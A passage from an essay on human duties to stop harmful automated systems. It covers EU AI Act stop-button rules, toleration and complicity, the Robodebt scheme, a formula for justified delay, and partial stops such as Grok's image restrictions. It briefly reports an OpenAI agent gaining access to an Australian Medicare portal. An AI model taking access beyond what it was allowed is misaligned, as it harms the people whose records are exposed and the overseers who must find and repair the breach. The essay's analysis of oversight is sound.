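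### Stop buttons under European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers civilian machines, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez) that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This would oblige the dispenser's maker to give the operator a working button, but it does not oblige her to press it.

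Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, to monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system's use. "Reason to consider" is a lower threshold than knowledge, so a hospital could not justify keeping the dispenser running by saying that nobody had yet confirmed the overdoses.

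On the ward, the hospital would normally be the deployer. The operator acts for it, and Article 26 requires it to give the people overseeing the system the competence, training and authority they need. The Act therefore applies to her mostly through her employer, and it does not specify what she personally owes a patient. Perez makes the related criticism that the Act's stopping requirement does not specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

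Neither article applies yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending regulation had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A drug dispenser would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device. Until then, a patient in a European hospital would have to rely on the operator's conscience, medical device law and ordinary negligence law.

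### What the duty requires besides stopping

Pressing stop at 10:00 would not have prevented the 10:03 overdose. The operator could also have phoned the nurses and told them to pull out the lines. The patient who received the overdose at 9:50 needed treatment, which nobody could give him without knowing what had happened. The operator is not responsible for that overdose, but if she told nobody about it until 10:40, she may be responsible for the damage that an antidote at 10:05 would have prevented.

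Warning people is therefore a separate duty, and it can remain when the operator cannot stop the machine. If the wire behind the button has snapped, she can still shout. Miller, likewise, could have called the fire brigade even if the fire was already too big for him to put out. The Boston authority tells riders to press the button and then call 911 at once, because stopping the escalator does not free a man whose shirt is around his throat.

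Sometimes stopping the source of a danger does nothing for the people it has already reached. In a German case from 1990, a company's leather spray had given customers breathing problems, some of them serious. The Federal Court of Justice held that the managers had a duty to recall the cans already in the shops, and that they could be guilty of causing bodily harm by failing to do so. Halting production alone would not have protected people who used those cans. If the fault in the hospital's dispenser is in its software, other hospitals may be running the same software, and their patients have an interest in hearing about the fault before those machines fail too.

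An operator also has to keep the means of stopping in working order. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop was possible but absent and the harm was physical, what was missing was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority. Models can misread incident reports, so the exact figure may be off. But the pattern suggests that for a machine like the dispenser, the duty begins with testing the button at 9:45, before anything needs to be stopped.

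Once the dispenser has stopped, the operator must not let anyone restart it until the fault is understood, and she should preserve its log. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found that none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what must be preserved and when operation may resume. A nurse who finds the dispenser idle at 10:50 and switches it back on could undo everything the operator achieved by stopping it.

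The duty to warn can fall on a company as well. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, ten to forty days after learning of it. The government needed to know even if the agent was no longer running by then, because whoever runs a portal is usually better placed than an outsider to check which records someone has opened, close the security gap and tell the people concerned.

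A company in this position can send a short warning first and the full account later. It can fairly say that it needs time for the full account, since a mistaken report of what its agent did would send officials looking for damage that never happened. The operator on the ward can also warn first. At 10:00 she does not know why the dispenser is faulty or how many patients it has harmed, but she can tell the nurses to disconnect it without knowing either.

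## Tolerating harm and complicity in it

An operator can leave a machine running while hating what it does. At 10:20 she may think the overdoses are dreadful and plan to end them as soon as the pharmacist rings back. In ordinary speech, she is tolerating them. To tolerate something is to knowingly leave it in place despite objecting to it and being able to stop it. Each part of this definition excludes some operators who also wait forty minutes.

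An operator tolerates the overdoses only if she objects to them. The philosopher Rainer Forst adds that she must still object after deciding to put up with them, because her reasons for accepting them outweigh the objection without cancelling it. If the pharmacist convinces her at 10:10 that the doses are correct, she is no longer tolerating the overdoses because she no longer objects to them, even if she is mistaken and they continue. An operator who wants the machine to run because she has a quota to meet, but objects to the overdoses, tolerates only the overdoses.

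Toleration also requires the power to interfere, or at least the belief that one has it. In *What Toleration Is* (2004), Andrew Jason Cohen requires only the belief. By his test, the operator whose wire has snapped tolerates the overdoses as long as she thinks the button works. If toleration requires real power, she does not tolerate them, though she has shown that she would if she had the power to stop them. Which definition is used makes little difference to how one judges her character. It matters more to a patient's family, who want to know whether she let something happen that she could have prevented.

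The last part is restraint, which Cohen says must be on principle, so a person who is too lazy or frightened to interfere does not count as tolerating anything. This suits writers who treat toleration as a virtue, as much of the literature on religion does. But people also say that a school tolerated bullying, without meaning that the head teacher held back on principle. This broader use fits the ward better, because the patients' complaint is that the operator knew and left the machine on, whatever her reasons. An operator who is still undecided is a borderline case. She has not chosen to hold back, but she has knowingly let the overdoses continue for forty minutes, and most people would say that she tolerated them.

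### Approving, condoning, conniving and failing to notice

People who accuse an operator of tolerating harm often use the word loosely, for conduct that is better or worse than toleration. Suppose the overdoses make the patients drowsy, and an operator leaves the dispenser on because she likes a quiet ward. She approves of the overdoses rather than tolerating them. Tolerating them would have been less bad, because an operator who tolerates overdoses still objects to them. She at least sees that something is wrong, and she may be easier to persuade to turn the dispenser off.

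*Condoning* usually comes after the event. Suppose a technician caused the fault by skipping a calibration. The operator stops the machine at 10:00, learns what he did, tells him not to worry about it and leaves it out of the log. She has condoned his negligence by treating it as if it did not matter, but she has not tolerated the overdoses, because she stopped them at once. Forgiving him would be different, because she could forgive him while still insisting that he did wrong and making sure that he answers for it.

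Someone who *connives* at a wrong shuts her eyes to it so that it can go ahead. For example, the technician mentions at 9:40 that he means to skip the calibration, and the operator makes an excuse to go into the next room. English divorce law once distinguished conniving from condoning by timing. A husband could not divorce his wife for adultery if he had connived at it by agreeing to it beforehand, or condoned it by knowingly taking her back afterwards.

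An operator who does not read the warning until 10:40 merely *fails to notice*. She cannot object to overdoses she does not know about, but she may still be to blame if she ought to have looked. If she guesses what the warning means and avoids reading it so that she can later say she did not know, English and American courts generally treat her deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. It is also morally closer to conniving than to inattention, since she would have no reason to avoid the screen unless she suspected what was on it.

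People can condone or connive at only what a person does, so the operator can overlook the technician's negligence but cannot forgive a pump. People can tolerate things that aren't anyone's actions, such as heat and back pain, as well as their neighbours. An operator can therefore tolerate a machine's harm even when she is the only person who has done anything wrong.

### Tolerating harm to other people

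Someone who tolerates her neighbour's trumpet playing is the one who suffers the noise. She could complain, but she gives up her claim to a quiet evening to keep the peace, or because he has an audition. That is her choice, and people may admire her for it. When the operator tolerates the system's harm, the patients suffer it and she does not, and she has no authority to give up their claims for them.

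Her reasons for waiting must therefore be ones that the patients could fairly be asked to accept. Wanting to avoid a row with the pharmacist might explain why she put up with a cold office, but it gives a poisoned man no reason to accept his overdose. Consent can justify waiting. Patients on chemotherapy agree to be made ill, so a nurse who leaves the drip running while they suffer does them no wrong. A serious danger to somebody else may also justify it, as when a sudden stop would cut off another patient's heart drug.

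Institutions seem to tolerate harm to other people all the time. A government that allows cars knows that some people will die on the roads. A hospital that buys drug dispensers knows that they will sometimes give wrong doses, but may still be right to buy them if nurses make more mistakes by hand. In 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, set out a well-known standard for such decisions. It defined tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it for certain benefits, while being confident that somebody is properly controlling it.

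The operator at 10:15 cannot rely on that standard. The hospital accepted a small chance of error for every patient, most of whom benefit from the dispenser, on the assumption that someone would stop it if it went wrong. She is the person responsible for stopping it, so by waiting she removes the condition that made the risk tolerable.

### Two accounts of complicity

A person who tolerates harm that someone else wrongly causes may be complicit in that wrong. Suppose nothing is broken, and the overdoses occur because the technician has set the dispenser above its safe limit to clear a backlog. The operator sees what he has done and says nothing. The technician is the principal wrongdoer, but whether the operator is his accomplice depends on what complicity is. Philosophers have given two main accounts of it.

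John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that an accomplice, like the principal, contributes causally to the wrong, but does so through the principal. On his view, someone who lends a burglar a ladder is complicit because the loan changes how the burglary goes, even though the burglar decides to commit it. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also require a causal contribution in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), but it need only be one that might have been essential to the wrong. For them, the degree of blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the accomplice contributed and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

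An American case shows why some accounts of complicity include contributions that might not have mattered. In 1892, four brothers in Alabama were chasing a man named Ross to kill him, and one of his relatives sent a telegram to warn him. A judge named Tally, who wanted the brothers to succeed, wired the telegraph operator to ask him not to deliver it. The brothers killed Ross. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but Alabama's supreme court held that Tally was complicit if he had deprived Ross of a single chance of life. An operator who keeps an alarm from the nurses may likewise deprive a patient of a chance, even if the nurses might have arrived too late.

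On the causal account, silence can be complicity if it contributes. The operator's silence affects what the technician does if he glances at her, sees that she does not object and carries on more confidently. If he does not know that she is in the building, her silence does not influence his thinking. It may still be true that he would have stopped if she had spoken, but the same is true of the gardener, if the gardener could also have seen the setting and complained. To distinguish the operator from the gardener, a causal theorist has to mention her duty, as philosophers did when they tried to explain which omissions are causes.

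Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they do together when each intends to do his part in it, even if his part makes no difference to the outcome. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be responsible for the fire.

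A person can take part in a joint plan by doing nothing, as a guard does when he agrees to leave a gate unwatched during a robbery. The same is true of the operator if she and the technician have agreed to clear the backlog by running the dispenser beyond its safe limits, and her job is to ignore the alarm. But an operator who has agreed to nothing and is too indifferent to object is not complicit on Kutz's account, even if objecting would have saved three patients from an overdose. Kutz can still blame her for neglecting her duty, which may be the better description because she and the technician are not acting together.

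The accounts also disagree about a shopkeeper who knowingly sells the technician a device for defeating the dose limit and does not care how the technician uses it. The shopkeeper contributes substantially to the wrong without participating in it, so he is complicit for Gardner but apparently not for Kutz. One could hold that either contribution or participation is enough for complicity. This view is less tidy than either theory, but it does not have to excuse the airman or the shopkeeper.

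### Silence from a person in authority

Silence is a stronger sign of approval when it comes from someone who could say no. In *R v Coney* (1882), an English jury convicted spectators at an illegal prize fight after the judge told the jurors, in effect, that being present was encouragement. A higher court quashed the convictions because a person can be present, even voluntarily, without encouraging anyone.

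The law is stricter with a person who has the right to control what is happening. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), a car travelled at a dangerous speed with its owner and a woman in the front seats, and the prosecution could not prove which of them was driving. The court still upheld the owner's conviction because, even if she had been driving, he was sitting beside her in his own car and could have told her to slow down, but did not.

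Even brief visits to the scene of a crime can encourage it if the visitor has authority. In 1948 a German court in the British zone of occupation convicted a man who had been present from time to time while others wrecked a synagogue. He had not planned the attack or damaged the building, but the court held that his occasional presence, his long-standing membership of the Nazi party and his knowledge of what was going on were enough to convict him. Judges on later international tribunals have cited the case when discussing the "approving spectator", whose presence encourages the wrongdoers because of his standing among them.

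A spectator encourages a wrongdoer only if the wrongdoer knows the spectator is there and would expect him to object if he disapproved. Both conditions hold when the operator on the ward watches the technician override the limit. The technician knows that her job includes stopping him, so he can reasonably take her silence as permission. A visitor who watches silently does not give him permission, because she has no authority to do so.

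### Whether one can be the accomplice of a machine

In the original case, a fault causes the overdoses rather than a technician. Nothing the operator does encourages the dispenser, which would run the same way in an empty room. This leads to a general argument that she cannot be complicit in the overdoses.

1. A person can be complicit only in a wrong that someone else commits as principal.
2. Only a moral agent can commit a wrong.
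3. The dispenser is not a moral agent.
4. So the dispenser commits no wrong.
5. So the operator cannot be complicit in what the dispenser does.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is close to a definition. One can accept its conclusion without excusing the operator, because she may be a principal herself. Criminal law has long treated a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent as the principal. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and put it aside, but the nurse's five-year-old found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. A dispenser is no more capable of guilt than a five-year-old, so an operator who leaves one running in order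 to kill a patient is responsible for his death as a principal, not as an accomplice.

This is less convincing for an operator who waits because she cannot be bothered to get up. Quinn's train serves the purpose of the person who controls it, but this operator is not using the dispenser for anything, so it seems wrong to say that she poisons her patients by means of it. She can still be the principal in a different wrong, that of leaving them to be poisoned when it was her job to protect them. That wrong is hers alone, and calling her an accomplice would understate it by suggesting a worse culprit.

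She may also be complicit with other people. Suppose the hospital's manager has known since the spring that this model overdoses patients and keeps it in use because replacing it is expensive. He wrongs the patients, and the operator helps to carry out his decision for as long as she leaves the machine on. She is complicit on the causal account, because his decision harms people only through staff who carry it out. On Kutz's account, she is complicit if she intends to do her part in running the ward his way. People speak naturally of complicity in an automated system because they usually have in mind the organisation that runs it.

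Complicity requires a guilty person to assist. If the manager bought a well-tested machine and the fault appeared without warning at 9:50, he did nothing wrong by installing it, so the operator cannot be his accomplice. That changes if he rings at 10:10, hears about the overdoses and tells her to carry on. He is then wronging the patients too, and how to divide the blame between him and the operator becomes a question about organisations.

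Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would reject the third premise for some machines. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it lacks consciousness, intentions and free will. They call such a machine *accountable*, meaning that it is the source of the evil and that people may correct, disconnect or delete it. They do not consider it *responsible* in the sense that would make blame appropriate.

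A dispenser that applies a fixed formula does not meet their third condition, but one that adjusts its formula as it learns from each patient may. So a software update could turn the operator from someone who neglects her duty into an accomplice, which is hard to believe if her conduct and the overdoses stay the same.

Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that a computer system has no intentions of its own. Its behavior results from what its designers and users intended, she argued, so it cannot be understood morally without them. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that moral agency requires consciousness, partly because praise and punishment make no sense for something that cannot experience them. Floridi and Sanders can answer Himma's point about punishment, because they have already separated accountability from blame. But that separation makes their account less useful for explaining complicity.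 A person can be complicit in a wrong even if the one who commits it is not to blame. Someone who, for money, helps a porter steal drugs is complicit in theft, even if the porter has an excuse because a gang is threatening his child. There is a wrong for the helper to share in because the porter could understand that stealing was wrong. If a machine only crosses a threshold for causing evil, there seems to be a harm to share in but no wrong.

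An operator who acts alone in delaying the shutdown of a faulty machine is better described as a principal who breaks her own duty than as an accomplice. Complicity is the right charge when other people are wrongly keeping the machine in use.

### Robodebt

For some years the Australian government had used tax records to look for people it might have overpaid in welfare benefits. In 2015 it introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that could raise debts from those records even if neither the person nor her employer had confirmed them. A person's entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a total for the year or for a period of employment, so the scheme spread the total evenly. Suppose a student lived on benefits for half a year and then earned $13,000 from a job in the other half. If the computer averaged this over all 26 fortnights, it would record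 earnings of $500 in each one and treat her as having failed to declare that amount while she was on benefits. Unless she explained the discrepancy, the scheme raised a debt against her and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which made 57 recommendations. She also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026).

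The scheme was most like an autonomous system after September 2016, when its online version went into full operation. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the computer sent 20,000 notices a week, whereas staff had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand before that. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed. Many had never replied because the letters went to old addresses.

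The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told Michael West Media that the benefits agency had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). The Royal Commission also learned of several people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

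The Department of Human Services ran the payments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. The overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* show what officials in the two departments had learned, and when.

| When | What officials learned | What followed | Time until averaging alone stopped being enough for a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
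| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from those its staff worked out by hand. | The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 with no explicit mention of averaging. | About five years |
| Early 2017 | The press reported demonstrably wrong debts, and a tribunal member held that averaging was unlawful. | Human Services altered the system but kept averaging. It did not appeal. | Almost three years |
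| August 2018 | An outside law firm wrote in a draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. | Fifteen months |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court. | Human Services recalculated that one debt and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion. | Eight months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. | A minister announced the change on 19 November. | Two months |

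Not everyone knew what each row describes, so the last column does not measure any one person's delay. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically changed it at the beginning of 2017.

Several people had the power to do that. The NACC found that Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, and resumed it after a favourable report from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. So the department could also have paused the system to find out whether it was lawful. Alan Tudge, the minister for Human Services, believed that a Cabinet decision bound him to keep averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed this, but said he could have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

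### Who tolerated what

Tudge comes closest to being an operator who tolerates harm. He tried to make the system easier to use and added a manual step before it applied an average. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor, but he still did not order a full review. Toleration requires objecting to the harm, and it is doubtful that he did. The Royal Commission found that he acted partly to save face, and he publicly defended the scheme. If he regretted only the bad publicity, he approved of the rest.

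His successor, Michael Keenan, more clearly approved of the scheme. In June 2018 he agreed to let officials stop people with such debts from leaving the country, and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure." But he had relied on the Ombudsman's report, so he may have thought the scheme was lawful.

The Royal Commission's findings about Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, describe something like conniving. The Commission concluded that she knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept silent. It also found that in January 2017 she told staff to stop preparing legal advice on averaging because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful. If this is right, she kept her department from finding out what she already suspected. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

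Annette Musolino was the department's chief lawyer, so her assurances carried weight that a junior clerk's would not have. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that she failed to advise her superiors in writing of the legal risk because she knew they did not want to hear it. When Renée Leon took over from Campbell and asked whether the scheme was lawful, Musolino assured her that it was. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Musolino either.

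Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, did not know about his own department's 2014 advice when he signed a letter telling the Ombudsman that the scheme complied with the law. The Royal Commission still criticised him for not asking. It was more lenient with Marise Payne, the minister for Human Services in 2015, who had no reason to expect her officials to use averaging after a proposal that implied they would not.

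Some people objected to the scheme but lacked the power to stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. Kristin Lumley at Social Services asked for permission to seek outside legal advice and was refused, and in 2018 she helped obtain the draft that nobody acted on. Neither woman tolerated the scheme, but Kutz's account might still make Taylor slightly accountable if she continued to process its cases. That seems harsh, since she did more than most of her superiors to end it.

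A clear example of condoning is hard to find, because officials did not admit to a wrong they could overlook. Their response to the tribunal's decisions comes closest. When somebody won an appeal, the department corrected that person's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income.

Like the dispenser, the computer was not a moral agent, but the government used it to issue unlawful demands, and so was a principal that other officials could assist. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, did more than stay silent. NACC found that in 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of one reply and giving a false account of it in another. The Ombudsman received the advice with the second reply and still chose not to question the scheme's legality in his report, so an honest reply might not have ended the scheme. On Gardner's account, that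 uncertainty makes her complicity harder to prove. It matters less for Lepora and Goodin, who require only that her deception might have been essential, much as Judge Tally's telegram might have led to Ross's death.

NACC also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled two Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Royal Commission thought he had also set out to mislead Cabinet, but NACC considered it possible that colleagues had by then persuaded him that no new law was necessary. It classed his conduct and Wilson's as serious corruption but referred neither of them for prosecution, because their admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court.

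The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the NACC examined a few specific events and asked whether anyone had acted dishonestly or breached the public's trust. An official who honestly thought the debts were regrettable, but let them continue because stopping them was somebody else's decision, could pass that test and still have tolerated the harm.

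## How long an operator may wait before stopping the machine

An operator who keeps waiting after an alarm may have a good reason. She may doubt that the fault is real, expect the stop itself to injure someone, or be unwilling to lose what the machine does for people it is not harming. Operators tend to give these reasons together at an inquiry, but each justifies a different amount of waiting. Doubt justifies waiting only until she finds out whether the fault is real, and the danger of stopping justifies waiting only until she has prepared a safer way to stop. The wish to keep the machine's benefits sets no such limit. A dispenser is as useful at 10:40 as it was at 10:00, so if its usefulness justifies leaving it on for forty minutes, it probably justifies leaving it on all day.

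### Waiting to find out whether the fault is real

Suppose that at 10:00 the operator's only evidence of a fault is a warning light, and that the pharmacist can find out for certain whether the doses are wrong by testing a sample. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, h the harm the machine does each minute if it is, c the harm that stopping the machine would do, and T the number of minutes until the pharmacist has the result.

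If she stops the dispenser now, the stop does its harm whether or not there was a fault, so the cost is c. If she waits and the fault is real, patients suffer T minutes of harm and she then has to stop the machine anyway. If she waits and the machine is sound, nobody is hurt. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected cost of waiting:

p·h·T + p·c.

Waiting is better than stopping now only if this is less than c, which means

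T < (1 − p)c / (p·h).

The limit is c/h, the time a faulty machine would take to do as much harm as a stop, multiplied by (1 − p)/p, the odds that the machine is sound. Suppose the fault causes 0.1 overdose a minute, slightly more than the dispenser's actual rate of one every thirteen minutes, and a stop would do as much harm as two overdoses. Then c/h is 20 minutes. The operator may wait that long at even odds, but hardly at all once she is nearly sure the machine is faulty.

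| Probability that the fault is real | Longest justified wait | Longest wait if the machine's harm counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.75 | 6.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.9 | 2.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 1 | none | none |

In the original case the operator knows of the fault at 10:00, so p is 1 and doubt justifies no waiting.

The formula assumes that stopping the dispenser does less harm than letting a confirmed fault continue. If the dispenser were due to switch itself off in ten minutes, a real fault would cause about one more overdose, and a stop as harmful as two overdoses would do more harm than it prevented. The formula also assumes that the test is decisive, that the fault causes harm at a steady rate, and that a stop does as much harm later as it would now. The five minutes the dispenser takes to stop do not affect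 the limit, because that delay is the same whenever the operator presses stop.

Someone who thinks harm from the machine should weigh more than harm from stopping it can count the machine's harm double, which halves every limit in the table. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and pressing the button would be doing harm to the patient who loses his heart drug, then c should count double instead. The operator could then wait 40 minutes at even odds.

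The result also depends on whether p fits the evidence, because a low enough p makes almost any wait look reasonable. In 2014 a release of toxic gas at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, killed four workers. Perez recounts that alarms had warned the control room of high pressure, but the staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The operator on the ward should therefore ask how often this alarm has been false, and whether anyone checked each time or just assumed it was.

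### When stopping does harm

Even an operator who is certain of the fault may have to wait if the machine is dangerous to stop. An abrupt halt at a refinery or chemical plant can release hazardous chemicals, so engineers plan the shutdown sequence in advance. Perez notes that American law makes a similar allowance. When a court halts a workplace operation that puts workers in imminent danger, it must let the employer end the operation in a safe and orderly way.

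Stopping a machine can also be dangerous if it is holding something in place. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in its cab, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. The firefighters had good reason to stop the burning locomotive, but to do so safely, someone also had to secure the train.

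For the operator on the ward, the danger is to the patient whose heart drug also comes from the dispenser. Suppose a nurse can connect him to another pump in eight minutes, which would reduce the harm of a stop from c to a smaller amount, c′. If the fault is certain, waiting S minutes for the nurse is worthwhile when

h·S < c − c′.

If the new pump reduces the harm of stopping from 2 overdoses to 0.5, waiting avoids 1.5 overdoses' worth of harm and adds 0.8, so the operator should wait. She presses stop at 10:08 and the dispenser stops at 10:13, in time to prevent the 10:15 overdose. The need to prepare would justify eight minutes of her forty-minute delay, provided she called the nurse at 10:00. If she did not call until 10:30, it cannot justify the half hour in which she prepared nothing.

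She should also tell people she is waiting, and why. Once a London Underground train has left a station, the passenger alarm alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes. The driver may stop at once or go on to the next platform, where it is safer to get out. This delay is sensible, but passengers may not know about it. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. Perez recounts that they saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. On the ward, a nurse who thinks the operator has missed the alarm might unplug the dispenser, cutting off the heart drug before the replacement pump arrives.

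### Losing what the machine provides

Now suppose that stopping the dispenser would injure nobody, but it is giving forty other patients their painkillers on time. If the operator stops it, nurses will have to bring these doses by hand, and some will be late.

These losses grow with the time the machine is idle, so let b be the benefit lost each minute. Stopping the dispenser during the pharmacist's test loses a benefit of b·T, since the operator can restart it if the doses turn out to be correct. Leaving it on causes an expected harm of p·h·T. Because T cancels out, the operator should stop the machine at once whenever p·h is greater than b, however short the test is. At even odds, she should stop it unless each minute without painkillers is at least as bad as a twentieth of an overdose.

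Many philosophers would object to counting the painkillers and the overdoses in the same sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match that will not finish for another hour. If their small pleasures added up, a large enough audience would justify making Jones wait. Scanlon thinks no audience would be large enough, because each viewer can complain only about missing part of a match, which is far less serious than an hour of shocks.

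John Rawls made the general point in 1971, when he accused utilitarianism of ignoring the distinction between persons. One person may accept pain today for her own pleasure tomorrow, but the viewers' pleasure does not compensate Jones for his pain. Similarly, the patient who receives the 10:15 overdose gains nothing from the painkillers that other patients receive on time.

A defender of the model can reply that the sum should include only injuries of similar seriousness. The operator would then count the danger to the heart patient but leave out losses like the viewers', such as slightly late painkillers or a missed quota. Many people who would free Jones at once also think that one should save two people rather than one from the same injury.

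The defender may add that the sum can be fair to each patient. Before the shift, no patient knows whether a fault would poison him or a stop would deprive him of a drug, so each has reason to want whichever rule makes an injury least likely. This reply is weaker when the operator knows who will bear each risk. If the fault affects only one room and the heart patient sleeps in another, waiting endangers only the patients in the first room, and stopping endangers only him. The operator may still have to choose between them, but she cannot say the rule was in everyone's interest.

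Some lost benefits are serious enough to count. After an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs. A federal court blocked the suspension, objecting that the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government soon issued another suspension with the same effect. The lost jobs are a good reason to inspect rigs quickly and let the sound ones restart, but a much weaker reason to leave a rig running when someone discovers a leak, because few people would lose their livelihoods if it stopped for a few days.

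### Partial stops

The operator may be able to stop just the part of the machine that is doing harm. If the fault affects one drug, she can block that drug and let the dispenser deliver the rest. A partial stop makes waiting easier to justify. Suppose she thinks the fault is as likely as not, and blocking the drug would cut the expected harm from 0.1 overdoses a minute to 0.02. The longest she may wait for the pharmacist's test then rises from 20 minutes to 100. But she gains that time only if the block works, so she has to check that overdoses have become rarer.

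Companies often prefer partial stops because they keep a product in use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, by updating their software. Perez notes that the update added alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road. This was much cheaper than taking the cars off the road, but it protected people only if drivers responded to the new alerts.

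In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI twice restricted the image tool in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Since late December, users had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared undressed or in underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Many appeared in public replies on X, so there was little doubt about what was happening.

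On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use it in the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also said that keeping the tool for subscribers would help hold people who misused it accountable. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok produced images only when users asked for them.

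The first restriction probably reduced the number of images, and a subscriber is easier to trace than an anonymous user. But it only limited who could use the tool, so subscribers could still make the same pictures. The second restriction targeted the harm itself. If xAI's engineers needed five days to build it, the company could have switched off all editing of photographs of people in the meantime. Users would have lost some entertainment, which seems a small loss compared with the injury to the women and children in the pictures. Musk's point about users affects how to share the blame, but it does not show that xAI needed to keep the tool on.

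Sometimes an operator has no partial stop available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a way of getting around their safeguards. Anthropic disputed that anyone had shown harm. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. By 1 July it had trained a filter against the method and restored access worldwide. If the filter had existed in June, far fewer people might have lost access. An operator who wants options between a full stop and no stop has to build them before needing them.

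### One more minute

Operators who wait forty minutes to stop a machine usually do so by repeatedly deciding to give it another minute, and few plan the whole delay at the start.

In a 1990 paper, Quinn imagined a man he called the self-torturer, who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has a thousand settings above zero, so close together that he cannot feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Every week the offer looks good, since he gains a large sum for no noticeable increase in pain. If he keeps accepting, he ends up in agony and would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

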